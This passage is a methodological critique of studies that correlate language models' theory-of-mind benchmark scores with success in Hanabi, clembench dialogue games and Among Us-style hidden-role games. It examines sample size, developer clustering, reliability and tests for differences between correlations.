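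Comparing the two confidence intervals by eye doesn't work either. Both correlations use the same fourteen models and the same game scores, so an unusual choice of models would tend to move them together. The two ToM scores also correlate with each other at 0.84, which is unsurprising given how much they overlap by design. Williams's test takes these connections into account. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the two correlations with the game score, $\bar r$ for their average and $r_{12}$ for the correlation between the two ToM scores, it calculates

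$$t=(r_1-r_2)\sqrt{\frac{(n-3)(1+r_{12})}{2R+\bar r^{2}\,\frac{n-3}{n-1}\,(1-r_{12})^{3}}}$$

$$R=1-r_1^2-r_2^2-r_{12}^2+2r_1r_2r_{12}$$

The difference $r_1 - r_2$ is 0.185 before rounding, $R$ is 0.117, and $t$ is about 1.71. With $n-3 = 11$ degrees of freedom, $t$ would have to exceed 2.20 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The p-value is about 0.11, so if both kinds of ToM were equally related to success, a difference at least this large would appear in roughly one study in nine.

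In *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, García-Pérez (2024) used simulations to compare ten tests for this situation. He found Williams's test the most accurate overall for small samples of normally distributed data. But his smallest samples had 20 cases, more than the fourteen models here, and strongly non-normal data distorted all ten tests. The Hanabi scores have a gap in the middle and are not normally distributed, so 0.11 is a rough figure.

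García-Pérez's comparison also includes a method by Zou, which gives an interval for the difference between the two correlations. Here that interval runs from −0.06 to 0.59. García-Pérez found the method less accurate when the sample is small and the two predictors are closely related, as is the case here. As a rough guide, though, the interval suggests that first-order ToM could be a far better predictor than second-order ToM or a very slightly worse one.

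The difference between the correlations is smaller when they are calculated on ranks. Williams's test still applies, because a Spearman correlation is a Pearson correlation calculated on ranks. *Comparison of Reachable Workspace Capacity to Real-World Arm Use Performance*, a study of stroke patients, uses the test this way. For the Hanabi ranks, $t$ is about 0.82 and the p-value is about 0.43.

Part of the original difference also depends on Llama 3.3 70B, which had the second-highest second-order score but averaged only 7.20 points. Without it, the correlations rise to 0.82 and 0.69, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.18 to 0.13.

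So the study doesn't establish that first-order ToM is the better predictor, or that the two are equal. If the true correlations were those observed, a study would need around 35 independent models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A study of that size seems feasible.

### Six of the fourteen models are Llamas

The calculations so far treat the fourteen models as independent, but six come from Meta, three from OpenAI and three from Alibaba. Models from one developer often share training data, methods and sometimes an earlier model. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, is a refined version of the Llama 3.1 series. If Meta's training made its models poor at both Hanabi and explaining hints, several rows of the table would reflect that single cause.

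The strictest correction is to average the models from each developer, which leaves five points:

| Developer | Models | Game score | First-order ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 6 | 7.64 | 76.07 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 19.84 | 79.02 |
| Alibaba | 3 | 23.58 | 79.79 |
| Google | 1 | 25.04 | 86.67 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 30.00 | 87.05 |

The correlation across developers is 0.86, higher than before. But with only five developers, its confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.99, so even the direction of the correlation is no longer certain.

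This correction is probably too strict. It treats GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 as one case even though their teams averaged 5.36 and 28.56 points, and it gives DeepSeek's one model as much weight as Meta's six. The fourteen models should provide as much information as somewhere between five and fourteen independent ones. If that number were eight, the interval around 0.76 would be 0.13 to 0.95.

With more models, researchers can estimate both levels separately. Linguists do this because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) examines whether the position of a language's affixes is correlated with the position of its adpositions (words like "in" and "with"). It estimates one correlation across language families and another among languages within a family. The within-family estimate is 0.50, but its interval runs from −0.67 to 0.98, so the data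 hardly constrain that correlation once the analysis allows for shared ancestry.

A simpler approach is to remove near-duplicates first. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) started with 2,415 models from Hugging Face, where many entries are slight variations on the same model. One version of its analysis treated two models as too similar if they had the same number of parameters and their names were no more than 20 single-character edits apart. That rule would count Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B as duplicates, but their second-order ToM scores differ by almost 17 points, so names are only a crude guide to how much new information a model adds.

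A confidence interval also doesn't account for kinds of models that the researchers left out. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found that scores on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, correlated at −0.64 (interval −0.71 to −0.54) in a set of 188 mostly well-known models. Across all 4,576 models on the same leaderboard, the correlation was about +0.50. Sha and Zhao attribute most of the reversal to the different mix of model sizes in the two sets. A precise correlation can therefore have the opposite sign in another selection of models, and Liang and colleagues did not choose their fourteen at random.

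### Noise in the two scores

Noise in the game scores lowers the correlation just as noise in the ToM scores does. If the errors in the two are unrelated, the observed correlation depends on the reliability of both:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{\text{reliability}_x\times\text{reliability}_y}$$

With a true correlation of 0.90 and reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.80, the observed correlation would be $0.90 \times \sqrt{0.72}$, or about 0.76.

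The published standard deviations allow an estimate of how reliable the Hanabi scores are. The variance between the fourteen models' average scores is about 112. With 30 games per model, luck contributes a variance of only about 0.9, so the reliability is above 0.99. Among the six weakest teams, the variance between averages is 1.7, of which luck contributes about 0.7, and the reliability falls to around 0.6. The scores can therefore reliably separate strong teams from weak ones but are poor for ranking the weak teams.

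Liang and colleagues don't give standard deviations for the ToM scores, so the reliability of the scores is unknown. If it were 0.85, correcting for noise would raise the correlation from 0.76 to about 0.83. The result would be no more certain, because the same correction applies to the limits of the confidence interval, which would become 0.43 and 1.

Researchers with access to every game could estimate the missing reliability by randomly splitting each model's games in half, calculating a ToM score for each half and checking how closely the two scores agree across models. Dementaviciute and colleagues did this with the items in their persuasion tests. Reliability was between 0.82 and 0.99 for eight of the nine tests, and correcting for it raised the average agreement among those eight only from 0.25 to 0.29, so noise is unlikely to explain why the tests disagreed. They also calculated an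 interval, from 0.00 to 0.50, that allowed for the choice of models. Both steps would be useful in studies of ToM and teamwork.

High reliability only means that a test gives consistent results. A model judge that always gave higher scores to confident explanations would be consistent, and the formula would not detect the bias.

### Large coefficients and small samples

Selective publication can also make small studies overstate a correlation. With fourteen models, a correlation has to reach 0.53 to be significant at the 5 percent level. If the true correlation is 0.3, about one study in six would reach 0.53 by chance. If only those studies were published, every published figure would overstate the link by at least 0.23. A supplement to *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI*, a paper on brain imaging, shows this by drawing repeated samples from 10,000 cases whose overall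 correlation is 0.3. In the small samples, the significant correlations are far higher than 0.3.

The same thing can happen within one study when researchers try several ToM scores, games or groups of models and emphasise the largest correlation. *LLM-Hanabi* shows no sign of this, since it also reports the weaker correlation. Selection would also have to be severe to produce 0.76 from a weak link. If the true correlation were 0.3, only about one in a hundred studies of fourteen models would find one that high. Some overstatement is still likely, because papers with striking correlations are easier to publish and more likely to be cited.

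The table below gives the smallest significant correlation and the confidence interval around an observed $r$ of 0.6 for different numbers of independent models.

| Independent models | Smallest significant $r$ | 95% interval around 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.75 | −0.28 to 0.93 |
| 14 | 0.53 | 0.10 to 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.21 to 0.82 |
| 42 | 0.30 | 0.36 to 0.76 |
| 160 | 0.16 | 0.49 to 0.69 |

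Estimating a correlation of 0.6 to within about 0.1 with 95% confidence would take roughly 160 models. A distance of 0.1 in $r$ corresponds to about $0.1/(1-0.6^2) = 0.156$ on the $z$ scale, and $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$ equals 0.156 when $n$ is about 160. Increasing the sample from 14 models to 42 would be enough to rule out a very weak link if the correlation stayed at 0.6.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend comparing benchmarks on at least ten models, preferably more, chosen at random from the whole range. Ten is the minimum for avoiding wildly unstable results, but it is too few to estimate a correlation precisely. Psychologists often aim for much larger samples. *The Factorial Validity of the Norwegian Version of the Multicomponent Training Distress Scale* cites a minimum of 240 to 250 people for a stable correlation, and 490 or more for a weak correlation between measures with a reliability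 of 0.7.

Psychologists can enlarge a sample by recruiting more people, but researchers who study language models are limited to the developers that exist. They could test many versions of the same few models, but this would add far more rows than independent cases. Sha and Zhao had more than 8,400 model evaluations but only about 700 distinct model families. Studies of this kind may therefore be unable to detect small differences between correlations, even when the games cost little to run.

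### A checklist for reading such a coefficient

- Count the models, then count the developers. The effective sample size is usually somewhere between the two numbers.
- Calculate the Fisher interval if the paper doesn't give one. If it does, check whether the interval allows for the choice of models or only for luck within the games.
- Look at the individual points. Cover the most extreme one, then a whole cluster, and see whether a pattern remains. Compare Pearson's $r$ with the rank correlation.
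- Check how widely the models' scores are spread. A high correlation across weak and strong models may be little help in choosing between two strong ones, and a low correlation among strong models is weak evidence against a link.
- If the paper ranks one predictor above another, look for a direct test of the difference.
- Look for the reliability of both scores, especially when a model judge produced one of them.
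- Find out how many correlations the researchers calculated and whether they reported all of them.

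## Seven models on belief questions and dialogue games

In *LLM-Hanabi*, the ToM scores and the team results came from the same games. Iseno, Ohashi and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately in *Analysis of the Correlation Between Theory of Mind and Dialogue Ability*. They gave seven language models three existing sets of written questions about beliefs and other mental states, had the same models play six dialogue games, and correlated the scores. A shorter Japanese version, *Theory of mindのベンチマーク指標は対話能力と関係があるのか*, followed in March 2026.

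Testing theory of mind separately from the games avoids several of the problems with the Hanabi scores. Every model answers the same questions, whatever happens in its games, and an answer key replaces the model judge. General ability could still raise both the test scores and the game scores.

The seven models were Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen3 32B, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded. Each comes from a different developer, so they are probably more independent of one another than the Hanabi models, six of which were Llamas. But three of the seven were also tested in *LLM-Hanabi*, so this study is not a fully independent check on its results.

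### The three question sets

Hi-ToM uses long variations on the Maxi story. In an example from *HI-TOM*, five people are in a workshop with a pear. Emma moves it to a blue suitcase and leaves. Charlotte and Benjamin leave next. Aiden moves it to a blue crate and leaves. Isabella puts it in a red chest and leaves last. Aiden then tells everyone, falsely, that the pear is in a blue drawer.

The zeroth-order answer is the red chest. The first-order answers depend on rules given with each story. One rule is that listeners believe a speaker who left the room after they did, so Charlotte thinks the pear is in the drawer, while Isabella, who left after Aiden, still thinks it is in the chest. Another rule is that speakers expect all their listeners to believe them, so the answer to the second-order question "Where does Aiden think Isabella thinks the pear is?" would be the drawer. Half of the stories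 contain claims like Aiden's.

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) tests models on 256 conversations, generated with a language model, in which characters leave and come back. In one, Linda tells the others that she has a golden retriever while Kailey is getting coffee. For a belief question about what breed Kailey would think the dog is, the model chooses between "golden retriever" and "she doesn't know". In two other formats, the model lists either everyone who knows a piece of information or everyone who could correctly answer a question about it.

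*ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest of the three. Its 2,860 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations cover emotions, desires, hints, white lies and social blunders as well as beliefs.

### The six games

Five of the games come from *clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023), and MutualFriends comes from *Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017).

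- **Taboo:** one player describes a word without using certain related words, and the other has three guesses.
- **Wordle:** the player has six attempts to find a five-letter word and learns after each one which letters are right.
- **Drawing:** one player describes a 5×5 grid of characters, and the other reconstructs it.
- **Reference Game:** one player describes one of three grids so that the other can pick it out.
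- **Private/Shared:** an agent answers a travel agent's questions about a trip. Along the way, a program asks it which details the travel agent already knows.
- **MutualFriends:** each player has a private list of friends, and they talk until they find the one they share.

Each model played with a copy of itself, except in Wordle, where a simple program supplied the feedback. In the clembench games, a program checks the format of every move and ends the game if a model keeps getting the format wrong. The game scores may therefore partly measure how well a model follows instructions.

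### The correlations, and how many there are

The table gives the main correlations. The last two columns use only the zeroth-order or first-order questions from Hi-ToM.

| Game | FANToM | ToMBench | Hi-ToM | Hi-ToM, zeroth-order | Hi-ToM, first-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Private/Shared | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Reference Game | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
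| Taboo | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Wordle | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| MutualFriends | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Average game score | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The bottom row is the correlation with each model's average score over the six games, not the average of the numbers above it.

With seven models, only a correlation above about 0.75 is significant at the 5 percent level. The 95 percent interval, calculated as for the Hanabi study, runs from 0.27 to 0.98 for FANToM, from −0.19 to 0.94 for ToMBench and from −0.46 to 0.90 for Hi-ToM. So the FANToM link is probably positive, but its strength is very uncertain. The ranking of the three question sets is also uncertain. By Williams's test, the difference between FANToM's 0.85 and Hi-ToM's 0.45 would be significant only if scores on the two sets correlated with each other above about 0.77. Iseno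 and colleagues don't report that correlation.

They acknowledge the small sample and say they looked for patterns that hold across many games and conditions. This helps less than it might seem to, because every row of the table uses the same seven models, so one unusual model can shift a whole column.

The tables in the Japanese version also contain 102 correlations between a ToM score and performance in a single game, of which 25 are significant at the 5 percent level. If all the true correlations were zero, we would expect about five to be significant by chance, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the overall pattern. But many of the 25 overlap. For example, FANToM's first-order questions are also part of its belief questions and its total score.

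The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to account for running so many tests, divides the 5 percent threshold by 102. A correlation then has to exceed about 0.96 to be significant. The only one that does is the 0.99 between Private/Shared and Hi-ToM's zeroth-order questions, which aren't about anyone's beliefs.

### Questions that involve no minds

Scores on zeroth-order questions correlate with the average game score at 0.84, about as highly as scores on first-order questions, at 0.80. The zeroth-order correlation is higher in five of the six games. To answer a zeroth-order question, a model has to follow an object through a long story and ignore false claims and irrelevant details, but it doesn't have to work out what anyone thinks.

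First-order questions also require this kind of tracking, so it could account for much of their correlation with the games. If the zeroth-order and first-order scores correlate at 0.9, holding the zeroth-order score constant would reduce the first-order score's correlation with the games from 0.80 to about 0.19. If they correlate at 0.7, it would fall to about 0.55. The published tables don't show which figure is closer to the actual correlation between the two scores.

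Iseno and colleagues suggest that these games mostly require an accurate picture of the world and first-order inference about the partner. This is a reasonable reading, but the Wordle result gives some reason to doubt the part about inference. Wordle has no partner whose beliefs matter, since a program supplies the feedback. If FANToM scores predicted success because they measure insight into a partner, Wordle should have one of the lowest correlations. It has one of the highest, at 0.89, which is hard to explain by ToM. The correlation for MutualFriends, where players have to keep track of what the other knows, is only 0.54, though with seven models the difference between the two correlations could easily be chance.

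Other skills correlate with these games too. Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025), in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, tested eight open models on the same five clembench games and two variants of Wordle. Working memory scores, like ToM scores, were more closely related to the games than to standard question-answering benchmarks. Logical and causal reasoning scores correlated with both the games and the benchmarks.

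One weakness of the zeroth-order result is that the questions are easy. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), Qwen3 32B with reasoning switched on answered all of them correctly. If most of the seven models also scored close to 100 percent, the 0.84 would depend on one or two models that made mistakes. Iseno and colleagues don't give each model's score by order, so readers can't check this. FANToM also includes plain factual questions about its conversations, and correlating scores on those with game performance would be a useful second comparison.

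### Two models behind the FANToM result

Iseno and colleagues also split FANToM's belief questions by whether the character had access to the information. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Character had access | Character did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80.3 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 62.3 | 80.2 |
| Grok 4 | 61.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2 | 62.5 |
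| Mistral Small | 92.1 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.2 | 20.2 |

The right-hand column correlates with the average game score at 0.91, and the left-hand column at −0.85. Iseno and colleagues conclude that dialogue depends on recognising that others' beliefs may differ from one's own. They note that Mistral Small and Qwen3 32B seem to act as if everyone knows everything.

That assumption explains most of the result. Each question has two options, so guessing would score about 50 percent. Both models score far below that when the character lacks the information. A model that always answered that the character knows would score 100 in the left-hand column and 0 in the right-hand one. The models' two-column averages fall between 57 and 79, a much narrower range than the right-hand column's 20 to 80.

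The difference between two models, Mistral Small and Qwen3 32B, and the other five accounts for 93 percent of the variance in the right-hand column. Because that column correlates with the average game score at 0.91, a label that only separates these two models from the other five must correlate with the game score at 0.76 or more in absolute value. So the result mostly shows that these two models, probably the smallest in the study, were also worse at the games. The negative correlation adds little, because the two columns correlate with each other at −0.85.

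The same habit may affect the comparison of question formats. FANToM's belief questions correlate with the average game score at 0.87, the questions about who knows something at 0.72, and the questions about who could answer at 0.59. All three formats require the same inference about who was present, and Iseno and colleagues conclude that asking directly about beliefs better indicates dialogue ability. But the formats also differ in scoring. Kim and colleagues give no partial credit for lists, so a model that gets one name wrong scores the same as one that gets them all wrong. The interval for 0.59 runs from −0.29 to 0.93, so this difference may not be real either.

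### Why second-order questions differ

| Question set | First-order | Second-order | Third-order | Fourth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANToM | 0.91 | 0.75 | – | – |
| ToMBench | 0.78 | −0.02 | – | – |
| Hi-ToM | 0.80 | −0.08 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

Scores on first-order questions are fairly close across the three sets, so much of the gap between FANToM and Hi-ToM comes from Hi-ToM's harder questions, which make up three-fifths of its total. Iseno and colleagues attribute the higher scores on FANToM to its use of conversations, but the overall scores don't separate the effect of format from that of belief order.

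On Hi-ToM, the correlation with game performance drops from 0.80 for first-order questions to −0.08 for second-order questions, which is a large drop even for seven models. The drop would be significant by Williams's test if first- and second-order scores correlated with each other above about 0.28, which is plausible for questions about the same stories. But the confidence interval around −0.08 runs from −0.79 to 0.72, so a fairly strong link between second-order inference and game performance is still possible.

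FANToM's second-order questions are probably the exception because many of them barely need second-order inference. For example, Linda saw Kailey leave, so what Linda thinks Kailey believes matches what Kailey believes. A model only has to notice who was absent, as it does for a first-order question. Kim and colleagues found that most models did slightly better on the second-order questions. A model that assumes everyone knows everything would get both kinds wrong, so Mistral Small and Qwen3 32B could produce a high correlation on either kind of question.

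*Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) distinguishes the order in a question's wording from its effective order, which is lower when layers of belief collapse into one another. The main test in its benchmark, HOPTOM, includes only questions in which no layers collapse. On these, GPT-6 Sol scored 92 percent at first order and 62 percent at second order, and the average for four recent models fell from 73.5 to 44.6 percent. Measuring the correlation again with questions like these would show more clearly whether second-order inference is related to performance in the dialogue games.

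Another problem is that the right answer to Hi-ToM's second-order questions can depend on artificial rules. Aiden knows that Isabella stayed in the workshop after him, so he might well expect her not to believe his lie, but according to the answer key he expects her to believe it. A model that reasons sensibly about people could therefore lose marks. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the correlation with the games was about the same for stories with claims like Aiden's (0.39) and without them (0.43).

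In ToMBench, second-order questions appear only in the false-belief task, whose stories follow a fixed template. GPT-4 already outscored people on that task in 2024. If all seven models scored close to the maximum, the narrow range of scores could by itself bring the correlation near zero.

Iseno and colleagues suggest that these six games don't require much higher-order inference, and they plan to add games that do. Their suggestion seems right for Drawing and Taboo, where success depends mostly on a clear description.

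### Would better belief scores improve dialogue?

The Japanese version recommends improving the kinds of ToM that correlated most strongly with the games, which were first-order inference in conversations and direct questions about beliefs. It concludes that this may be an effective way to improve dialogue, but states more firmly in an earlier passage that the results show it is. The correlations can't establish either claim, since nobody trained a model on these questions and then measured how well it played the games.

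The scores can also rise without much else improving. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, adding up to four answered questions from related stories to the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on Hi-ToM from 41 to 60 percent, and Qwen2.5 7B's by a similar amount. Hi-ToM therefore partly measures familiarity with its stories and rules.

*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) trained a small model on a mixture of lower- and higher-order Hi-ToM questions. The model then scored 73 percent at first order, 78 at second, 87 at third and 94 at fourth, although the training had included no fourth-order questions. Before training, it had done best at first order. A model that had learned to reason about beliefs should not do better on fourth-order questions than on first-order ones, so it had more likely learned a pattern in how the stories are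 written. There is no reason to expect such a pattern to help the model play Taboo.

Newer models may have little room left to improve on Hi-ToM. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) reports scores between 98.5 and 100 percent for four recent models with a method that builds up each character's perspective in turn.

The best support for the recommendation comes from an experiment on MutualFriends. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BEDA*, trained a small separate model to estimate what each player believed about the shared friend, and used the estimates to choose what the players said. GPT-4's success rate rose from 75 to 82.5 percent with the estimates, but was only 75.1 percent with random beliefs. GPT-3.5 improved from 10.7 to 41.1 percent, though it reached 32.6 percent when just asked to reason step by step. Qwen2.5 7B did slightly worse with the estimates.

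So better information about a partner's beliefs can help at least some models in MutualFriends, even though performance in this game has the weakest correlations with FANToM and ToMBench. The size of a correlation across seven models is therefore a poor guide to where work on ToM would improve performance.

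## Hidden-role games and which inferences go with winning

In most of the dialogue games that Iseno and colleagues used, two players work towards the same result. In hidden-role games such as Werewolf, Mafia and Among Us, a majority who don't know each other's roles have to find an opposing minority among them who do. In *Carrot-Parsnip*, one of the simplest of these games, a single Parsnip hides among four Carrots through three rounds of conversation.

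These games mix cooperation with competition. The majority has to pool what its members know and infer who is lying. The minority tries to mislead the majority, so it has to infer which lies the others will believe.

The result of a game is a poor measure of either skill. Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) point out in *MafiaScope* that an agent that votes correctly may be guessing. Their software for Mafia therefore asks agents privately what they believe, using copies of their conversations so that the questions don't affect the game. AmongUs-X, a benchmark based on Among Us, also asks agents for their beliefs and reports how those beliefs correlate with winning.

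### How AmongUs-X works

In the Carnegie Mellon master's thesis *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) tested 21 models in 8,718 games. Each game has four or five crewmates and one or two impostors on a map of 14 rooms. Crewmates complete tasks, while impostors kill crewmates and pretend to do tasks. Players can see only who is in their own room.

When someone reports a body or presses an emergency button, the living players meet, speak in three rounds and vote. The player with the most votes leaves the game. Crewmates win by voting out every impostor or finishing all their tasks. Impostors win when the living crewmates no longer outnumber them or when time runs out.

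Before anyone speaks, and again just before the vote, each player states how likely every other player is to be an impostor and how it plans to vote. Mirakhor calculates eight ToM metrics from these answers and from the simulator's records.

The simulator helps both sides. After a kill, it gives the impostor a false alibi and a choice of three lies. It also checks what players say about their movements and can add labels such as "LIE DETECTED" to listeners' prompts. Mirakhor added this help because models otherwise confessed to kills or described rooms they had never visited. But with these labels, players may sometimes be able to catch a liar just by reading the prompt.

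In 1,920 of the games, one model played every role. In the other 6,798, which involved 20 models, one model played all the crewmates and another played all the impostors. Mirakhor calls these games cross-play, but each model's teammates were still copies of itself, so the study doesn't test how well a model works with unfamiliar teammates.

### The two ratings

Mirakhor rated each model separately in the two roles, using its log-odds of winning. The table gives the correlations across the 20 models in cross-play.

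| Metric | What it measures | r with crewmate rating | r with impostor rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | How close a player's beliefs are to the true roles | 0.81 | – |
| Deceptive efficacy | How far crewmates' suspicion of an impostor falls during a meeting | – | 0.22 |
| Objective viability | Tasks completed or crewmates killed, combined with survival | −0.44 | 0.47 |
| Consensus | How closely one side's voting plans agree | 0.83 | 0.50 |
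| Social influence | How much the other players' voting plans change | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Belief volatility | How much a player's own suspicions change | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Alibi grounding | Overlap between the rooms a player claims and those it visited | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Zero-shot coordination | Spread of teammates over the map; overlap of the rooms they claim | −0.22; −0.42 | 0.00; −0.12 |

Several of these metrics, such as spread over the map, don't involve beliefs. Winning can also change a metric. A crew that votes out the impostor early leaves its tasks unfinished, which probably explains why objective viability correlates with fewer crewmate wins.

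With 20 models, the 95 percent interval around the 0.81 correlation runs from 0.57 to 0.92, so the link with detection looks statistically reliable. But the rating isn't adjusted for a model's opponents, so some crews may have high ratings because they met weak impostors. Mirakhor ran 74 of the 380 possible pairings, and none matched an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, with a closed one. Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended thinking faced only the same model with extended thinking, while Qwen3 32B faced nine different models as a crewmate.

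Mirakhor also tried two rating systems that give more credit for beating strong opponents. The correlation with detection fell to 0.44 with Bradley–Terry ratings and 0.48 with TrueSkill. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.44 is right at the threshold of statistical significance.

These ratings only partly solve the problem. They compare models through shared opponents, but no chain of games connects the open-weight models with the closed ones, so the difference between the two groups' ratings depends on the rating systems' starting assumptions. The true correlation could be nearer to either figure.

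### Detection is close to winning

The detection score is one minus the average squared error of a player's beliefs:

$$\text{detection}_i=1-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(b_i(j)-y_j\right)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of players, $b_i(j)$ is the probability player $i$ assigns to $j$ being an impostor, and $y_j$ is 1 if $j$ is an impostor and 0 otherwise. Suppose one of four other players is the impostor. A crewmate who puts 100 percent on the impostor scores 1, and one who puts 100 percent on an innocent player scores 0.5. A crewmate who knows nothing and gives each player 25 percent scores 0.81.

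That last score is high, which makes it a useful comparison for the models. The third column below gives the score for stating the same probability for everyone, calculated from the number of players at the start. The other figures are Mirakhor's averages for self-play.

| Crewmates | Impostors | Score for knowing nothing | Models' average score | Crew win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 94% |
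| 5 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 92% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 46% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 65% |

The models did somewhat better than this baseline with one impostor and about the same with two. Although the baseline shifts a little as players die, Mirakhor's conclusion that detection is "solved" is clearly too strong. Crews can win with such modest scores because they only need more votes on the impostor than on anyone else.

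Mirakhor also reports that the models' stated probabilities were accurate in cross-play, differing from the actual frequencies by less than 0.02 on average. The data behind this figure look wrong, because only 2 to 6 percent of the judged players were impostors, and one or two impostors among four to six other players should give at least 17 percent. With so few impostors, a model could look accurate by suspecting almost nobody. In self-play, where about 29 percent of the judged players were impostors, the average difference was 0.106.

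Even a perfect measure of detection would be hard to separate from winning. Mirakhor found that crews won almost entirely by voting out impostors. The second set of beliefs comes just before that vote, in the same games that determine the rating, so we would expect the rules alone to produce much of the correlation. A crewmate may also identify the impostor by seeing a kill, which requires no inference about anyone's beliefs.

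The link between detection and winning could be much weaker in a version where crews can win without finding anyone. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, built a version of Among Us in Minecraft for models that can process images. In 192 games with two of these models, crewmates won 105 times, 98 of them by finishing their tasks and only 7 by voting.

Consensus has a similar problem. Agreement directly helps a crew win because the crew needs to concentrate its votes. Crewmates will also agree if they have all identified the impostor, and copies of one model may agree because they make the same guesses. The correlation of 0.83 is therefore weak evidence that skill at working together, separate from skill at detecting the impostor, helps crews win.

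### Deception, kills and survival

Deceptive efficacy is the average fall in crewmates' suspicion of an impostor over a meeting:

$$\Delta S_i=\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{j\in O_i}\left(b_j^{\text{before}}(i)-b_j^{\text{after}}(i)\right)$$

where $O_i$ is the set of living crewmates who gave both answers. If average suspicion rises from 30 to 40 percent, the score is −0.10. In self-play, all 21 models had negative averages, from −0.167 to −0.005. Mirakhor concludes that impostors win without successfully deceiving anyone.

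The metric can't support that conclusion. Crewmates also raise suspicion by sharing true observations, so an impostor who limits the rise to 5 points when it would have been 20 has deceived them quite well. An impostor whom nobody suspects before the meeting can hardly lower suspicion further. The simulator's lie labels may also make things worse for impostors.

Agarwal, Rana and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in *WOLF*, a benchmark based on Werewolf, where models deceive convincingly but are weak at detecting deception. The two benchmarks define these skills differently, so neither pattern is likely to hold for language models in general.

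The second impostor metric, objective viability, is the one that Mirakhor treats as survival. It combines the share of crewmates an impostor kills, $\pi$, with the share of the game it survives, $\sigma$:

$$\eta_i=\frac{2\pi_i\sigma_i}{\pi_i+\sigma_i}$$

With a single impostor, the game ends as soon as the crew votes the impostor out. By this definition, the impostor survives the whole game whether it wins or loses, so $\sigma$ is always 1 and the score depends only on kills. Against four crewmates, one kill gives 0.40, two give 0.67, and three give 0.86 and win the game. This metric, like detection, is therefore close to the result itself, so a correlation of 0.47 is lower than one might expect.

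Mirakhor gives an interval of 0.25 to 0.61 for the correlation of 0.47, calculated by repeatedly resampling meetings within games. This accounts for chance variation in the games but not in which models were tested. Treating the 20 models as the sample widens the interval to 0.03 to 0.76. For deceptive efficacy, the first method gives −0.10 to 0.42 and the second gives −0.25 to 0.60.

The data therefore don't establish that survival matters more than deception. By Williams's test, the difference between 0.47 and 0.22 would be significant only if the two metrics correlated with each other above about 0.83. In self-play they correlate at 0.54. The order also changes with the number of impostors:

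| Crewmates | Impostors | r for deceptive efficacy | r for objective viability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

Mirakhor writes that survival dominates deception in all four versions, but these figures support that only with two impostors.

The contrast between the roles is somewhat better supported. A rough test that treats the two correlations, 0.81 and 0.22, as independent gives a p-value of about 0.01. With Bradley–Terry ratings, however, the correlations are 0.44 and 0.19, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

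### Do good detectors make poor impostors?

Mirakhor reports a correlation of −0.62 between detection as a crewmate and objective viability as an impostor, and interprets it as a trade-off. It isn't clear which data produced this correlation. It is based on 11 models according to the text but 21 according to the caption of the matching graph, and the graph plots combined scores from several metrics. Recalculating from the published averages gives −0.48 for all 21 models (interval −0.75 to −0.06) and −0.76 for the 11 open-weight models.

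Whichever figure is right, it comes from self-play, where a model's impostors face crewmates run by the same model. If the model is good at detection, its impostors have harder opponents and less time to kill. The correlation would then be negative even if good detectors were also capable impostors.

The correlation between deception and winning has the same problem. In self-play, deceptive efficacy correlates with impostor wins at 0.65, but holding detection constant reduces the correlation to about 0.15. Most of the original correlation could arise because weak crews are easier both to fool and to beat, rather than because deception helps impostors win.

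Games against a common set of opponents are a better test. Ahn and colleagues had 12 models play every pairing in both roles, 1,152 games in total, and found that win rates in the two roles correlated at +0.71. With 12 models, the confidence interval runs from 0.23 to 0.91. One would expect a positive correlation if general ability helped in both roles.

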